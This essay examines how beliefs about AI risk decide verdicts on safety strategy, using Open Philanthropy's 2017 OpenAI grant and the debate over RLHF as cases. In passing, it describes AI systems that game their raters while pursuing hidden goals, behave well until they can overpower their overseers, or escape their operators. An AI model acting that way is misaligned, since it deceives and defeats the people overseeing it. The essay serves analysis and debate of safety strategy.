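# How Assumptions About AI Risk Decide Verdicts on AI Safety Strategy

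## What a risk model is and how it enters a verdict

AI safety strategy consists of the choices people make to try to lower the chance that artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe. Over the past decade, these people have given money to AI companies, taken jobs inside them, published research that made AI systems both better behaved and more useful, and settled for weaker laws than they wanted. Observers who share their aim still disagree about which of these choices helped. They disagree partly about facts, such as whether a piece of research sped up the industry. They also interpret the facts using different beliefs about AI itself, which they often leave unstated.

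A *grader* is anyone who judges a past or present strategic decision. The grader's *verdict* is that the decision was a success or a mistake, and it always involves a comparison with the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened if the decision had gone the other way. *Alignment* is making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. *Timelines* are estimates of how soon AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe will exist. *P(doom)* is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or permanent loss of human control. A *risk model* includes timelines and P(doom), and is a grader's whole set of beliefs about how AI could cause catastrophe, how likely and how soon that is, and what would prevent it.

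### How far apart the estimates are

Published values of p(doom) span almost the entire scale. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists the investor Marc Andreessen at 0%, the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun below 0.01%, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. Surveys better show what most informed people think. In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts asked researchers who had published at leading AI venues how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and it released the answers in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, the median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. About a quarter of respondents said 25% or more. Only a tenth of those invited replied, and researchers at the companies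 that build the most capable models are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less.

People who work on the risk give higher figures. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, from February 2026, covers 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The sample doesn't represent experts in general, because people who think the risk is negligible seldom go to such summits.

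The public debate in September 2026 produced more estimates. After Jacob Coxon resigned in protest from the frontier lab Anthropic, Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment there, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje* describes interviews in which Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the odds to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, told Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All* that the risk belongs in the same category as aliens landing tomorrow.

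These figures are less comparable than they look. Hubinger's covers extinction within ten years, while the safety leaders' covers extinction or disempowerment over most of a century. One of those leaders put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said would not necessarily make the future bad. Sources also report different numbers for the same person. For Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award for deep learning, Grey and Segerie's list gives 10–20%, Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, gives "between 10% and 50%", and Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, give about 50%. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, traced part of the disagreement among experts to how familiar each one was with the main safety arguments.

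Timelines vary as much. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The date was 2047 in the previous round, in 2023, and 2059 in the 2022 round. But when the survey asked about automating all *occupations*, the answer was 2098, and AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap. The safety leaders put artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human jobs, at 2033. In April and May 2026, the expert panel behind Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave a median of 2050, assuming AGI comes before 2100. The safety leaders' date is 17 years earlier than the panel's, even though their definition of AGI is harder to meet because it includes physical work and the panel's does not.

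Short timelines and high p(doom) went together only weakly among the 59 safety leaders (the correlation between AGI year and p(doom) was −0.25). But timelines were related to strategy. Leaders who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on the danger of misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned towards spending less.

### How hard alignment might be

Verdicts on safety work usually depend most on beliefs about *alignment difficulty*, which is how much new understanding people need before they can align very capable AI. Chris Olah of Anthropic described this as a spectrum from very easy to impossible. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* turns the spectrum into a scale, where each level corresponds to the method that would be just sufficient.

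| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing special: capable systems follow the common-sense meaning of their instructions |
| 2 | Training on human feedback: people rate a model's answers, and training favours the ones they prefer |
| 3 | Feedback from AI as well, to cover cases that human raters miss |
| 4 | Scalable oversight: AI helps people supervise work they could not check alone |
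| 5 | Scalable oversight that AI researchers help to improve |
| 6 | Oversight with interpretability tools, which look for signs of deception inside the model |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous but still containable systems, to learn how misalignment arises |
| 8 | Theory worked out in advance, because experiments would come too late or be too dangerous |
| 9 | A new kind of AI to replace deep learning |
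| 10 | Nothing: alignment is impossible |

The levels are ordered but unevenly spaced, and the nature of the problem changes at two of the boundaries. Above level 3, a system that understands its own situation may learn to produce whatever its raters reward while it pursues something else, so good behaviour is no longer good evidence of alignment. Above level 7, a sudden jump in ability makes all earlier alignment methods useless at once, which the researcher Nate Soares calls a "sharp left turn". When GPT-4 was the reference model, the essay placed the methods then in use between levels 2 and 3.

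The scale also explains how the same work can help or harm depending on the true difficulty. Suppose the true difficulty is level 8 and a team perfects a level 2 method. The resulting model is pleasant, obedient on the surface and easier to sell, but its deeper fault remains and is harder to notice. Its commercial success also attracts money for more powerful models. If the true difficulty had been level 2, the same team would have solved the problem. Nobody knows the level, which leads to a complaint the essay describes: "everyone more optimistic about alignment than me is just working on capabilities."

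### Three graders

Three invented graders help show how a verdict depends on a risk model. The *tractable-alignment grader* thinks the risk is serious but that developers can probably extend current methods to meet it, and so puts most of the probability on levels 2 to 6. The *hard-alignment grader* thinks current methods will almost surely fail and that time is short, and so puts most of it on level 8 and above. Many real people would spread their probability across the whole table.

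The *normal-technology grader* comes from a different tradition and expects AI to spread slowly and stay controllable, so that catastrophe is unlikely. This risk model comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who set it out in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They restated it that September in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. In their view, before a more capable model can affect society, someone has to turn it into a product, users have to learn to work with it, and organisations and laws have to change around it. Each stage limits how fast AI can spread, and a more capable model does not remove these limits, because they lie outside the model. Harm arises at deployment, where people have many chances to intervene.

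They hold that people can keep AI under control without aligning it, and that doing so "doesn't even seem particularly hard". This is a stronger claim than "alignment will turn out to be easy". If they are right, much of the ten-level scale loses its importance. For catastrophic risks they recommend resilience, meaning many defences spread across society. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, from May 2026, they call attempts to keep dangerous AI out of most hands brittle, because such attempts depend on a single chokepoint.

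The obvious objection is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years, treats it as the crux. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that even repeated redesigns would not get a system past bottlenecks in the outside world. This reply seems stronger for economic growth than for control, since a system that escapes its operators need not wait for hospitals and banks to adopt it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, and gives self-improvement as the example.

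### A formula for the verdict

Many of the disputed decisions have a common structure. They pay for, or make possible, some safety work, and they also bring powerful AI closer, which leaves everyone less time to prepare. A simple formula sets one against the other:

V = a·s − d·m

V is the net cut in the probability of catastrophe, in percentage points, that the grader credits to the decision. The decision's safety work has probability *a* of addressing the real problem, and if it does, it cuts the probability of catastrophe by *s*. The decision also loses *d* months of preparation, each of which would have cut that probability by *m*. All of these are measured against what would have happened without the decision. If a rival would have published the same result four weeks later, *d* is at most about a month, however important the result.

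The risk model affects the verdict mainly through *a* and *m*. *a* is roughly the probability a grader gives to those of the ten levels at which the work would be useful, so the same grader will have one *a* for feedback training and another for interpretability. Timelines affect *m*. A month is about 4% of the time left for preparation if two years remain, but less than half a percent if twenty years remain.

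In this example, the graders agree that a decision has s = 1 percentage point and d = 0.5 months. All the numbers are invented.

| Grader | a | m (points per month) | a·s | d·m | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tractable-alignment | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.05 | +0.65 |
| Hard-alignment | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.25 | −0.20 |

The two graders agree that the decision lost half a month and gained one point if the work was the right kind, but one calls it a success and the other a mistake. Of the 0.85-point difference between their scores, 0.65 comes from *a*, the belief about difficulty, and 0.20 from *m*, the belief about the value of time. In this example, the belief about difficulty therefore counts for about three times as much.

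A *flip point* is the value of an assumption at which the verdict changes. V is zero when a·s equals d·m, so the flip point for *a* is d·m/s. For the hard-alignment grader, the flip point is 0.25, which means that someone who values a month at half a point should approve of the decision once the chance that the work addresses the real problem exceeds one in four. For the tractable-alignment grader, it is 0.05, which is the value the hard-alignment grader already gives *a*. A tractable-alignment grader who adopted that value and changed no other assumption would therefore be indifferent to the decision but would not condemn it.

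The flip point for *d* differs widely between the two graders. With the other numbers fixed, the tractable-alignment grader approves of the decision until the speed-up reaches seven months, while the hard-alignment grader turns against it at a tenth of a month, about three days. If historians proved that the decision sped up AI by two weeks, two months, or half a year, neither grader would have reason to change sides, because all of these values lie between the two flip points. People can therefore argue about how much a decision sped up AI even when no plausible answer would settle their disagreement over whether it was good.

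For the normal-technology grader, both terms of the formula are close to zero. Someone who puts the entire risk at a tenth of a percent cannot credit any decision with cutting it by a full percentage point, so *s* has to shrink, and *m* shrinks with it. The verdict then depends on whether the decision produced useful products, whether it concentrated power in a few companies, and whether it left institutions better able to cope with ordinary harms. "Close to zero" is an assumption made for this illustration; Narayanan and Kapoor give no probabilities in the original essay. In *At a glance*, they list a 2024 essay whose title calls AI existential risk probabilities "too unreliable to inform policy", so they would probably decline to fill in the table at all.

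The formula gives every lost month the same value, which is reasonable for a loss of half a month but doubtful for a loss of five years. It leaves out influence gained, trust lost and precedents set, unless a grader can convert them into *s* or *d*. It also assumes the grader has settled on one risk model, though someone torn between two might prefer a choice that does tolerably well under both.

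### Why p(doom) settles nothing by itself

In public argument people tend to ask for a single number and infer the rest from it. P(doom) appears nowhere in the formula, however, and two people with the same p(doom) can value the same action quite differently. Growiec and Prettner break the number into parts. Let p₁ be the probability that transformative AI, able to do every economically valuable task better than people, arrives within some period. Then p₂ is the probability that such AI takes over the key decisions, p₃ the probability that its goals are misaligned when it does, and p₄ the probability that an initially aligned AI cannot be corrected when something later goes wrong. Doom can come by either of two routes:

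p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

With all four parts at 0.5, p(doom) is about 19%. With p₁ = 1, p₂ = 0.3, p₃ = 0.3 and p₄ = 0.5, it is between 19% and 20%. Growiec and Prettner offer both sets as illustrations, because no one has yet asked experts to estimate the parts separately. A measure that lowers the chance of an AI takeover by ten percentage points would cut p(doom) by 3.75 points under the first set of beliefs and by 6.5 under the second. The measure is nearly twice as effective under the second set, even though p(doom) is almost the same in both.

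The effect is stronger in their most pessimistic row, where p₁ is 0.95 and both p₂ and p₃ are 1, for a total risk of 95%. The only chance of survival is that the AI isn't built, so each percentage point taken off p₁ adds a point to the chance of survival. Work to make the AI controllable or better aligned doesn't help unless it lowers p₂ or p₃, which are both certain in this risk model. A grader with these beliefs would praise almost anything that delays AI and see little value in other work.

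A person certain of doom *whatever anyone does* believes that no safety work can lower the risk, so *s* is zero, and that no extra month can lower it either, so *m* is zero too. V is then zero for every action. Such a person can't cite catastrophic risk as a reason to condemn a researcher for joining a frontier lab or to praise one for refusing. To condemn the researcher on those grounds, they would have to believe that the lost months would have lowered the risk. Anyone who says both "we are certainly doomed" and "that decision made things worse" must be giving up one of the two claims, usually the certainty.

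P(doom) limits how much any action can reduce the risk, since a 2% risk cannot fall by five percentage points. Within that limit, the verdict on an action depends on how much it would change the risk, which can't be determined from a single estimate of the total risk.

### Judging by results and judging by foresight

A verdict can rest on how a decision turned out or on what the people who made it could have known. The formula suits the second kind of judgment because *a* is a probability. Judging by results means replacing *a* with 1 if the work addressed the real problem and with 0 if it did not. With the value the hard-alignment grader places on a month, the decision in the example then scores either +0.75 or −0.25. The −0.20 in the table is the average of these two scores, weighted by their probabilities, 1 in 20 and 19 in 20. A decision that this grader was right to call bad may therefore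 still turn out well, and that result would not show that it had been a good decision.

Judging by results also requires a theory of AI risk, though it appears not to. Catastrophe has not happened so far, which is what nearly every risk model predicted. Even if the world comes safely through the arrival of very powerful AI, a grader who put the risk at 25% would also have considered that the most likely outcome. The results anyone can observe are intermediate ones, such as a law passed, a safety team hired, or a product that sold well. To say whether they raised or lowered the chance of catastrophe, a grader has to go back to *a* and *m*.

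One difficulty with judging by foresight is deciding whose beliefs to use. They could be the decision-maker's own, those of a typical well-informed person at the time, or the grader's today. The AI Impacts surveys show how much the second and third can differ. In 2022 the median researcher expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2059, 37 years later. By the end of 2024 the expected year was 2042, only 20 years after 2022. A month lost in 2022 was therefore about 1/444 of the time people then thought they had, but 1/240 by the later estimate. If *m* rises in proportion, using the later estimate nearly doubles the harm attributed to every decision from 2022. A critic who uses that estimate against someone who acted in 2022 has to show that the evidence for it could have been found at the time.

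## Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended giving OpenAI, then a non-profit less than two years old, $30 million, at $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy helps Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna give away their fortune. As part of the deal, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. OpenAI later became a *frontier lab*, which is a company that builds the most capable AI models. The grant is an early case of *lab engagement*, which means funding, advising or working at a frontier lab to make it safer.

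### What the funder expected to gain

OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by offering general support and a partnership. It thought the money would probably do some good by itself, but its main reason for the grant was the chance to influence how OpenAI handled safety and governance. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, for study of future policy problems and for good basic research.

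Open Philanthropy wanted a close relationship with one of the few industrial groups openly aiming for transformative AI, by which Karnofsky meant AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Its technical advisers thought OpenAI and DeepMind best fitted this description. It expected such groups to give people a place to do useful safety research and to make worry about AI risk respectable among other researchers.

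The grant was far larger than Open Philanthropy's others in the field, and Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for the size. It was willing to spend a lot on a small chance of a very large effect. It distrusted plans that reached more than ten years ahead, so it preferred to be in a position to react to events rather than bet on one line of research. It also argued that work on AI risk would matter most if transformative AI came within 20 years, and that in that case OpenAI was fairly likely to have much more influence over the outcome than organisations that worked only on reducing risk.

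Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its own technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It also described an earlier disagreement with OpenAI about whether spreading AI widely would reduce or increase the risk. It did not discuss whether the grant might bring dangerous AI sooner.

### The objection in 2017

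Others raised that question within weeks. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, Hoffman argued that the organisation did harm whether or not its research led towards superintelligence. If the research did lead there, OpenAI gave DeepMind a close competitor. A lab with a comfortable lead can stop to check its work, but two close rivals will each be tempted to skip steps for fear of the other. Publishing the results would bring in more competitors. If the research did not lead there, OpenAI was drawing money, recruits and Karnofsky's time away from people working directly on alignment. The grant was larger than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to four such groups combined.

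Hoffman thought the second case likelier. OpenAI's later importance has made that hard to maintain, and most critics now rely on the first.

Readers disputed the race argument at once. One pointed out that Google Brain and Facebook's AI laboratory were older than OpenAI, so the field had never been a contest between two groups. Another thought DeepMind had done far more to start a race when its program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1, which alarmed governments and scientists across East Asia. A third expected people to take safety proposals more seriously when they came from a group that also did leading research. Hoffman conceded that DeepMind's lead might be exaggerated, but noted that Open Philanthropy too had treated DeepMind as the only other serious institution. This is a good reply because, if OpenAI was one of only two organisations that mattered, influence over it was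 more valuable and any harm from strengthening it was greater.

### Whether OpenAI needed the money

The grant was large relative to OpenAI's early funding. Elon Musk, OpenAI's best-known early donor, gave $38 million, according to KIOS's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). One critic of the grant cited a 2017 cloud-computing bill of $7.9 million, a quarter of OpenAI's expenses that year, which implies total expenses of about $32 million. One year's instalment of the grant would have covered nearly a third of that total.

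Moskovitz has nevertheless argued that the grant did not help bring OpenAI into existence, and he sees effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without it. He thinks OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so moved up its 2019 fundraising and the creation of its for-profit arm. Alternatively, the other first-round donors would have given more. The history behind Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026, fits this account. KIOS reported that the founders decided nearly a decade ago that they needed a for-profit entity to raise large sums.

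Critics replied that the right comparison is with an OpenAI that had less money or worse terms. Research at the frontier is partly luck, one of them argued, and money buys more attempts. In this critic's illustration every experiment costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of a spectacular result. If OpenAI already has F million dollars, another $30 million raises its chance of at least one such result by

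0.99^F × (1 − 0.99^30)

If F is 38, which counts only Musk's donation, the increase is about 18 percentage points. It is 1.3 points if F is 300, and about a thousandth of a point if F is 1,000. The founding donors had spoken of up to $1 billion, so the size of the increase depends on how much of that OpenAI could have drawn on.

The two sides agree that without the grant OpenAI would have had less time before it needed investors. Moskovitz infers that commercial money would have arrived sooner, which would have sped up AI. His critics infer that OpenAI would have had less to show investors, which would have slowed AI down. They therefore disagree about whether the grant itself slowed AI down or sped it up, and neither argument depends on how hard alignment is.

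Karnofsky defended the grant in *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, a January 2023 interview with the podcaster Patel. He accepted that faster progress is bad because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI was probably more concerned about the risks than whatever company would otherwise have taken its place. He also judged the grant separately from OpenAI's record, because much of the grant's purpose was to gain a part in early decisions.

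Elsewhere in the interview, Karnofsky described his job as finding ten things to do, nine of which might fail embarrassingly, for the sake of one great success. That policy is reasonable when failures only waste money, but it is a weaker defense of a grant whose failure might have made the danger worse. Karnofsky did tell Patel, though, that he tries hard to understand such downsides before a large decision.

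### The board seat and the crisis of November 2023

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, citing a possible conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, joined the board the same year. Many commentators treat Toner as Karnofsky's successor. On that view, the grant's record includes the board's dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Altman returned within days, and Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, lost their seats.

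Much of the evidence about the dismissal comes from the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, report Toner's testimony that the board acted on a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. The process began when Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, came to Toner with concerns. Sutskever confirmed writing a memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He later signed a letter supporting Altman's return, to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Altman rejected the accounts of dishonesty.

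Mira Murati, who briefly replaced Altman, testified that he had sown distrust among executives, but she also wanted him to stay and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) also reports testimony from Shivon Zilis, a former director, that the board had voiced extreme concern about ChatGPT being released without any communication to them. This is damaging evidence for anyone who values the seat as a means of oversight, because a director can't influence a release without hearing about it.

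One critic judged the grant by its results and concluded that it had achieved little for governance, because the board could not remove Altman. A defender judged it by what could be foreseen, answering that prediction markets had given Altman a real chance of staying out and that the same critics would have counted the seat as a success if he had. A third commentator thought the seat had been valuable and placed the mistake years after the grant, when the seat's holders failed to protect it. At the start of 2023 roughly half the board came from the safety side, and a year later none of it did.

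Graders also disagree because their risk models differ. Murati feared that OpenAI would fall apart. A grader who thought alignment was tractable and thought well of OpenAI's safety teams would share that fear. For a grader who thought alignment was hard, the collapse of a leading lab might have gained some months of time, provided its staff did not regroup somewhere with weaker oversight. On the day after the dismissal, one supporter of the grant worried that Altman might found a less cautious lab, or that he might return and remove the safety-minded directors, as he later did.

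The crisis is weak evidence for or against the grant. Karnofsky told Patel that the seat had been for a few years, and the dismissal came six years after the grant. Sutskever, who initiated the dismissal, did not owe his position to Open Philanthropy. Crediting or blaming the grant also requires assuming that without it nobody like Toner would have been on the board.

### Which assumptions turn the verdict

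In a 2023 debate among effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and time, a critic argued that even a 0.001% contribution to the AI race could make the grant very harmful. A defender replied that a speed-up that small would be an excellent trade if the grant made OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, though the defender believed the actual speed-up was much larger. The critic's instinct was that a 0.1% speed-up would outweigh the 5% increase in focus, but a good counterargument could have changed the critic's mind.

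The formula V = a·s − d·m weighs a decision's safety gains against the preparation time it loses. If powerful AI was ten years away, shortening the wait by 0.001% would lose 53 minutes. Even if a month of preparation is worth half a percentage point of risk, as the hard-alignment grader believes, losing 53 minutes adds only 0.0006 points. That loss would outweigh the grant's safety benefit only if the benefit were even smaller.

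The defender thought more serious harm came from people motivated by AI risk going to work at OpenAI, and estimated that they had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years. The grant wasn't the reason most of them joined, but it may have encouraged some by acting as an endorsement.

The table uses the two graders' earlier values, with *a* at 0.7 and 0.05 and *m* at 0.1 and 0.5. It sets *s* at 0.5, meaning that the seat would cut the risk by half a point if the safety work it encouraged was the right kind. Both that figure and the 5% share of the hiring effect are invented.

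| Effect of the grant on timing | d (months) | V, tractable-alignment | V, hard-alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| It delayed commercial funding, and AI, by a month | −1 | +0.450 | +0.525 |
| It sped AI up by 0.001% of ten years | 0.0012 | +0.350 | +0.024 |
| It sped AI up by 0.1% of ten years | 0.12 | +0.338 | −0.035 |
| It caused 5% of an 18-month speed-up from hiring | 0.9 | +0.260 | −0.425 |

The tractable-alignment grader approves of the grant in every row and would stop approving only if the speed-up reached three and a half months. The hard-alignment grader would stop at a day and a half. If Moskovitz is right about the fundraising, the grant gained time, and the hard-alignment grader likes it even more than the tractable-alignment grader does. The dispute about OpenAI's finances could therefore change the hard-alignment grader's verdict even if that grader's view of alignment stayed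 the same.

For the tractable-alignment grader, the important unknown is *s*, how much the seat accomplished. In the bottom row, the verdict is against the grant if *s* is below about 0.13 points. If Karnofsky's presence changed nothing, *s* is zero, and both graders should regret any speed-up.

The 20-year argument supports Open Philanthropy's case less than it appears to. Short timelines make influence over a leading lab more valuable, which raises *s*. They also make each month of preparation more valuable, which raises *m*, but Open Philanthropy didn't count this effect. If *s* and *m* both double, V doubles and keeps its sign.

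This also bears on a recent criticism from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI catastrophe for two decades. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025) claims that Open Philanthropy and the wider movement had bad timelines and bad estimates of the chance of ruin, and that these beliefs controlled funding. One reply says that most AI safety money backed scenarios that combined timelines under 30 years with a misalignment risk above 10%. The 2017 grant fits what the reply says about timelines, since the case for the grant relied on transformative AI arriving early. Yudkowsky's complaint about the chance of ruin is harder to answer here, because a funder who thought alignment was very hard would have set *a* low and worried more about *d*.

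The table also assumes that Open Philanthropy would otherwise have kept the money. One critic calculated that $30 million could have funded, for about a decade, an organisation with the 2017 budget of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded to work on alignment theory. In the discussion of *What just happened*, a retrospective on the alignment field, a commenter contrasted MIRI, which had not made the situation much worse, with Open Philanthropy's funding of OpenAI, which some writers think did. Another objected that funding MIRI in 2016 would have meant funding a small team's attempt to build self-improving AI, but others disputed that MIRI still had such a plan. A hard-alignment grader who trusts theoretical work must also count the lost chance to fund it against the grant, though a tractable-alignment grader would expect less from that work.

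Moskovitz sounds less settled than his account of the fundraising suggests. In October 2025 he mentioned his early donations to OpenAI and his role as an observer on Anthropic's board, and said he did not feel "super resolved" about whether work on capabilities also creates dangerous capabilities. According to Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, he now expects powerful AI soon, but around the time of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, he thought such systems would never scale. He also said researchers saw the GPT-2 release as dangerous because it was the "starting gun" of the race. GPT-2 came out during the three years of the grant. That doesn't show that the grant paid for it, but it makes it harder to assume that the grant didn't speed up AI development at all.

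A grader who sees AI as a normal technology would give little weight to these changes in catastrophic risk and would ask whether a donor's seat on a non-profit board can restrain a company that Ortutay and O'Brien put at $852 billion. Oversight of the company has not become much more independent. Inside Philanthropy (2026) found that most directors of the foundation meant to hold the company to its mission also sit on the company's board.

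### The funder's own questions

Open Philanthropy promised an informal review every year and a deeper one after three years, guided by three questions. The first was whether the partnership had concretely changed OpenAI's activities or changed Open Philanthropy's own thinking. The public evidence is thin, and nobody has publicly tied a particular OpenAI decision to Karnofsky's presence on the board. Moskovitz says that Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them, but adds that influence on a board is hard to establish. Another commenter recalled an Open Philanthropy researcher saying that the board seat had led to good changes that confidentiality agreements kept secret.

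The second question was whether OpenAI still seemed to be one of the few leading groups. It does, and this was the best forecast in the 2017 case. Open Philanthropy had predicted that a small non-profit would likely be extraordinarily important if AI progressed quickly. The critics' objection has force because OpenAI did become a leading group.

The third question was how closely Open Philanthropy and OpenAI's leadership agreed on the main issues of AI risk. In 2017 Open Philanthropy described that leadership as highly aligned with its own values and knew of no clear disagreements. Since then, seven OpenAI leaders, including Open Philanthropy's adviser Dario Amodei, have left to found a rival, and a board that included a former Open Philanthropy analyst has dismissed the chief executive. Piedmont Exedra reported that in May 2026 three witnesses, including a former safety employee and a director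 who had voted for the dismissal, gave testimony suggesting that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission. *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that the jury rejected Musk's suit later that month. The verdict decided his legal claims but did not restore the agreement that Open Philanthropy had described in 2017.

To decide on renewal, Open Philanthropy would also ask whether OpenAI appeared to be a significant positive force for reducing AI risk, or whether the partnership was tangibly helping it become one. Graders might be able to answer the second question from board minutes and candid interviews, but that evidence would not settle the first if they disagree about whether OpenAI's kind of safety work can succeed.

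## Research on learning from human feedback and the charge that it sped up AI

Paul Christiano, one of the two OpenAI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy, worked from 2017 to 2020 on *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour. He meant it as a step towards alignment. OpenAI later used RLHF to build ChatGPT, and critics have argued that a safety project had helped start a commercial race. Their charge is about *capabilities spillover*, the extent to which safety work also makes AI more powerful or profitable.

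### How the method works

A language model first learns to predict text, most of it from the web. This stage, pretraining, gives the model most of its knowledge but leaves it erratic. Given a question, it may simply carry on with five more questions, as a web page might. Developers usually then train it on good answers written by people, a stage known as supervised fine-tuning. RLHF follows:

1. The model produces several answers to the same request, and people mark the ones they prefer.
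2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. It gives each answer a score *r*, and the developers fit the scores so that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. A penalty usually keeps it close to its starting point, because otherwise it can drift into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate.

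Two answers with equal scores each have an even chance of winning a comparison. A one-point lead raises the chance to 73%, and a two-point lead to 88%. Once the reward model has learned from a limited number of comparisons, it can score far more answers than people could read, which makes the method practical.

This procedure trains for safety and usefulness in the same way. If raters mark down instructions for making a weapon, the model refuses such requests more often. If they prefer clear and relevant answers, it becomes a better assistant. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes both effects and notes that the method makes a model much more usable if it has only been pretrained. The safety gain also has commercial value, since a chatbot that insults customers is hard to sell. The method's main weakness is that it rewards whatever raters approve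 of, including wrong answers that look right.

### Christiano's defence

In 2023, soon after ChatGPT's success, Christiano published a defence of the research on learning from human feedback. He had first written about the idea in 2015. When he joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he considered demonstrating it with simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing. Geoffrey Irving started a larger team in 2018 to apply the method to language models, and Christiano led it after Irving left for DeepMind.

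Christiano never thought RLHF would be enough. He expected it to run into trouble where people could not judge the consequences of an AI's actions, and where an AI behaved well until it could overpower its overseers. But before 2017, most researchers he spoke to thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical for more mundane reasons, so they took little interest in these deeper failures. It is hard to recruit people to work on a problem that RLHF would not fix when nobody has built RLHF or observed the problem. Some of the proposed remedies also require training on human judgments. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and developers train them on the judge's decisions.

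He also thought that others would have developed RLHF anyway, because its commercial value was growing, cruder methods worked nearly as well, and safety researchers were a small part of the field and were not trying to speed it up. He compared refusing to make AI useful in order to slow it down to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that the public will resent taxes more.

His remaining argument was that if AI products stay clumsy, people will underestimate the models behind them and invest less. When they discover their mistake, spending can jump from a low base, making progress faster and more abrupt. Christiano preferred a world in which training the first transformative AI costs $10 billion to one in which it costs $1 billion, because spending would have less room to increase suddenly. He expected most effective safety work to happen when researchers had systems close to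 being dangerous, and he thought faster progress later would cancel most of the benefit of slowing down now.

In a footnote added much later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had put him among the top 100 people accelerating AI but not the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. He called both figures wild guesses. They are consistent with each other, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

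Christiano admitted that he had underestimated, by a factor of roughly a hundred, how large models had to be for debate and similar methods to start working. The criticism he found most compelling was therefore that researchers could have left RLHF to others and worked in the meantime on methods that suited small models.

### Habryka's reply and the $10 billion

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, answered that RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, the OpenAI model of 2020. He credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success. ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, and he considered this equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He also doubted that others would have done the work. Anthropic was the only other lab with its own RLHF system, and many of its staff had come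 from OpenAI.

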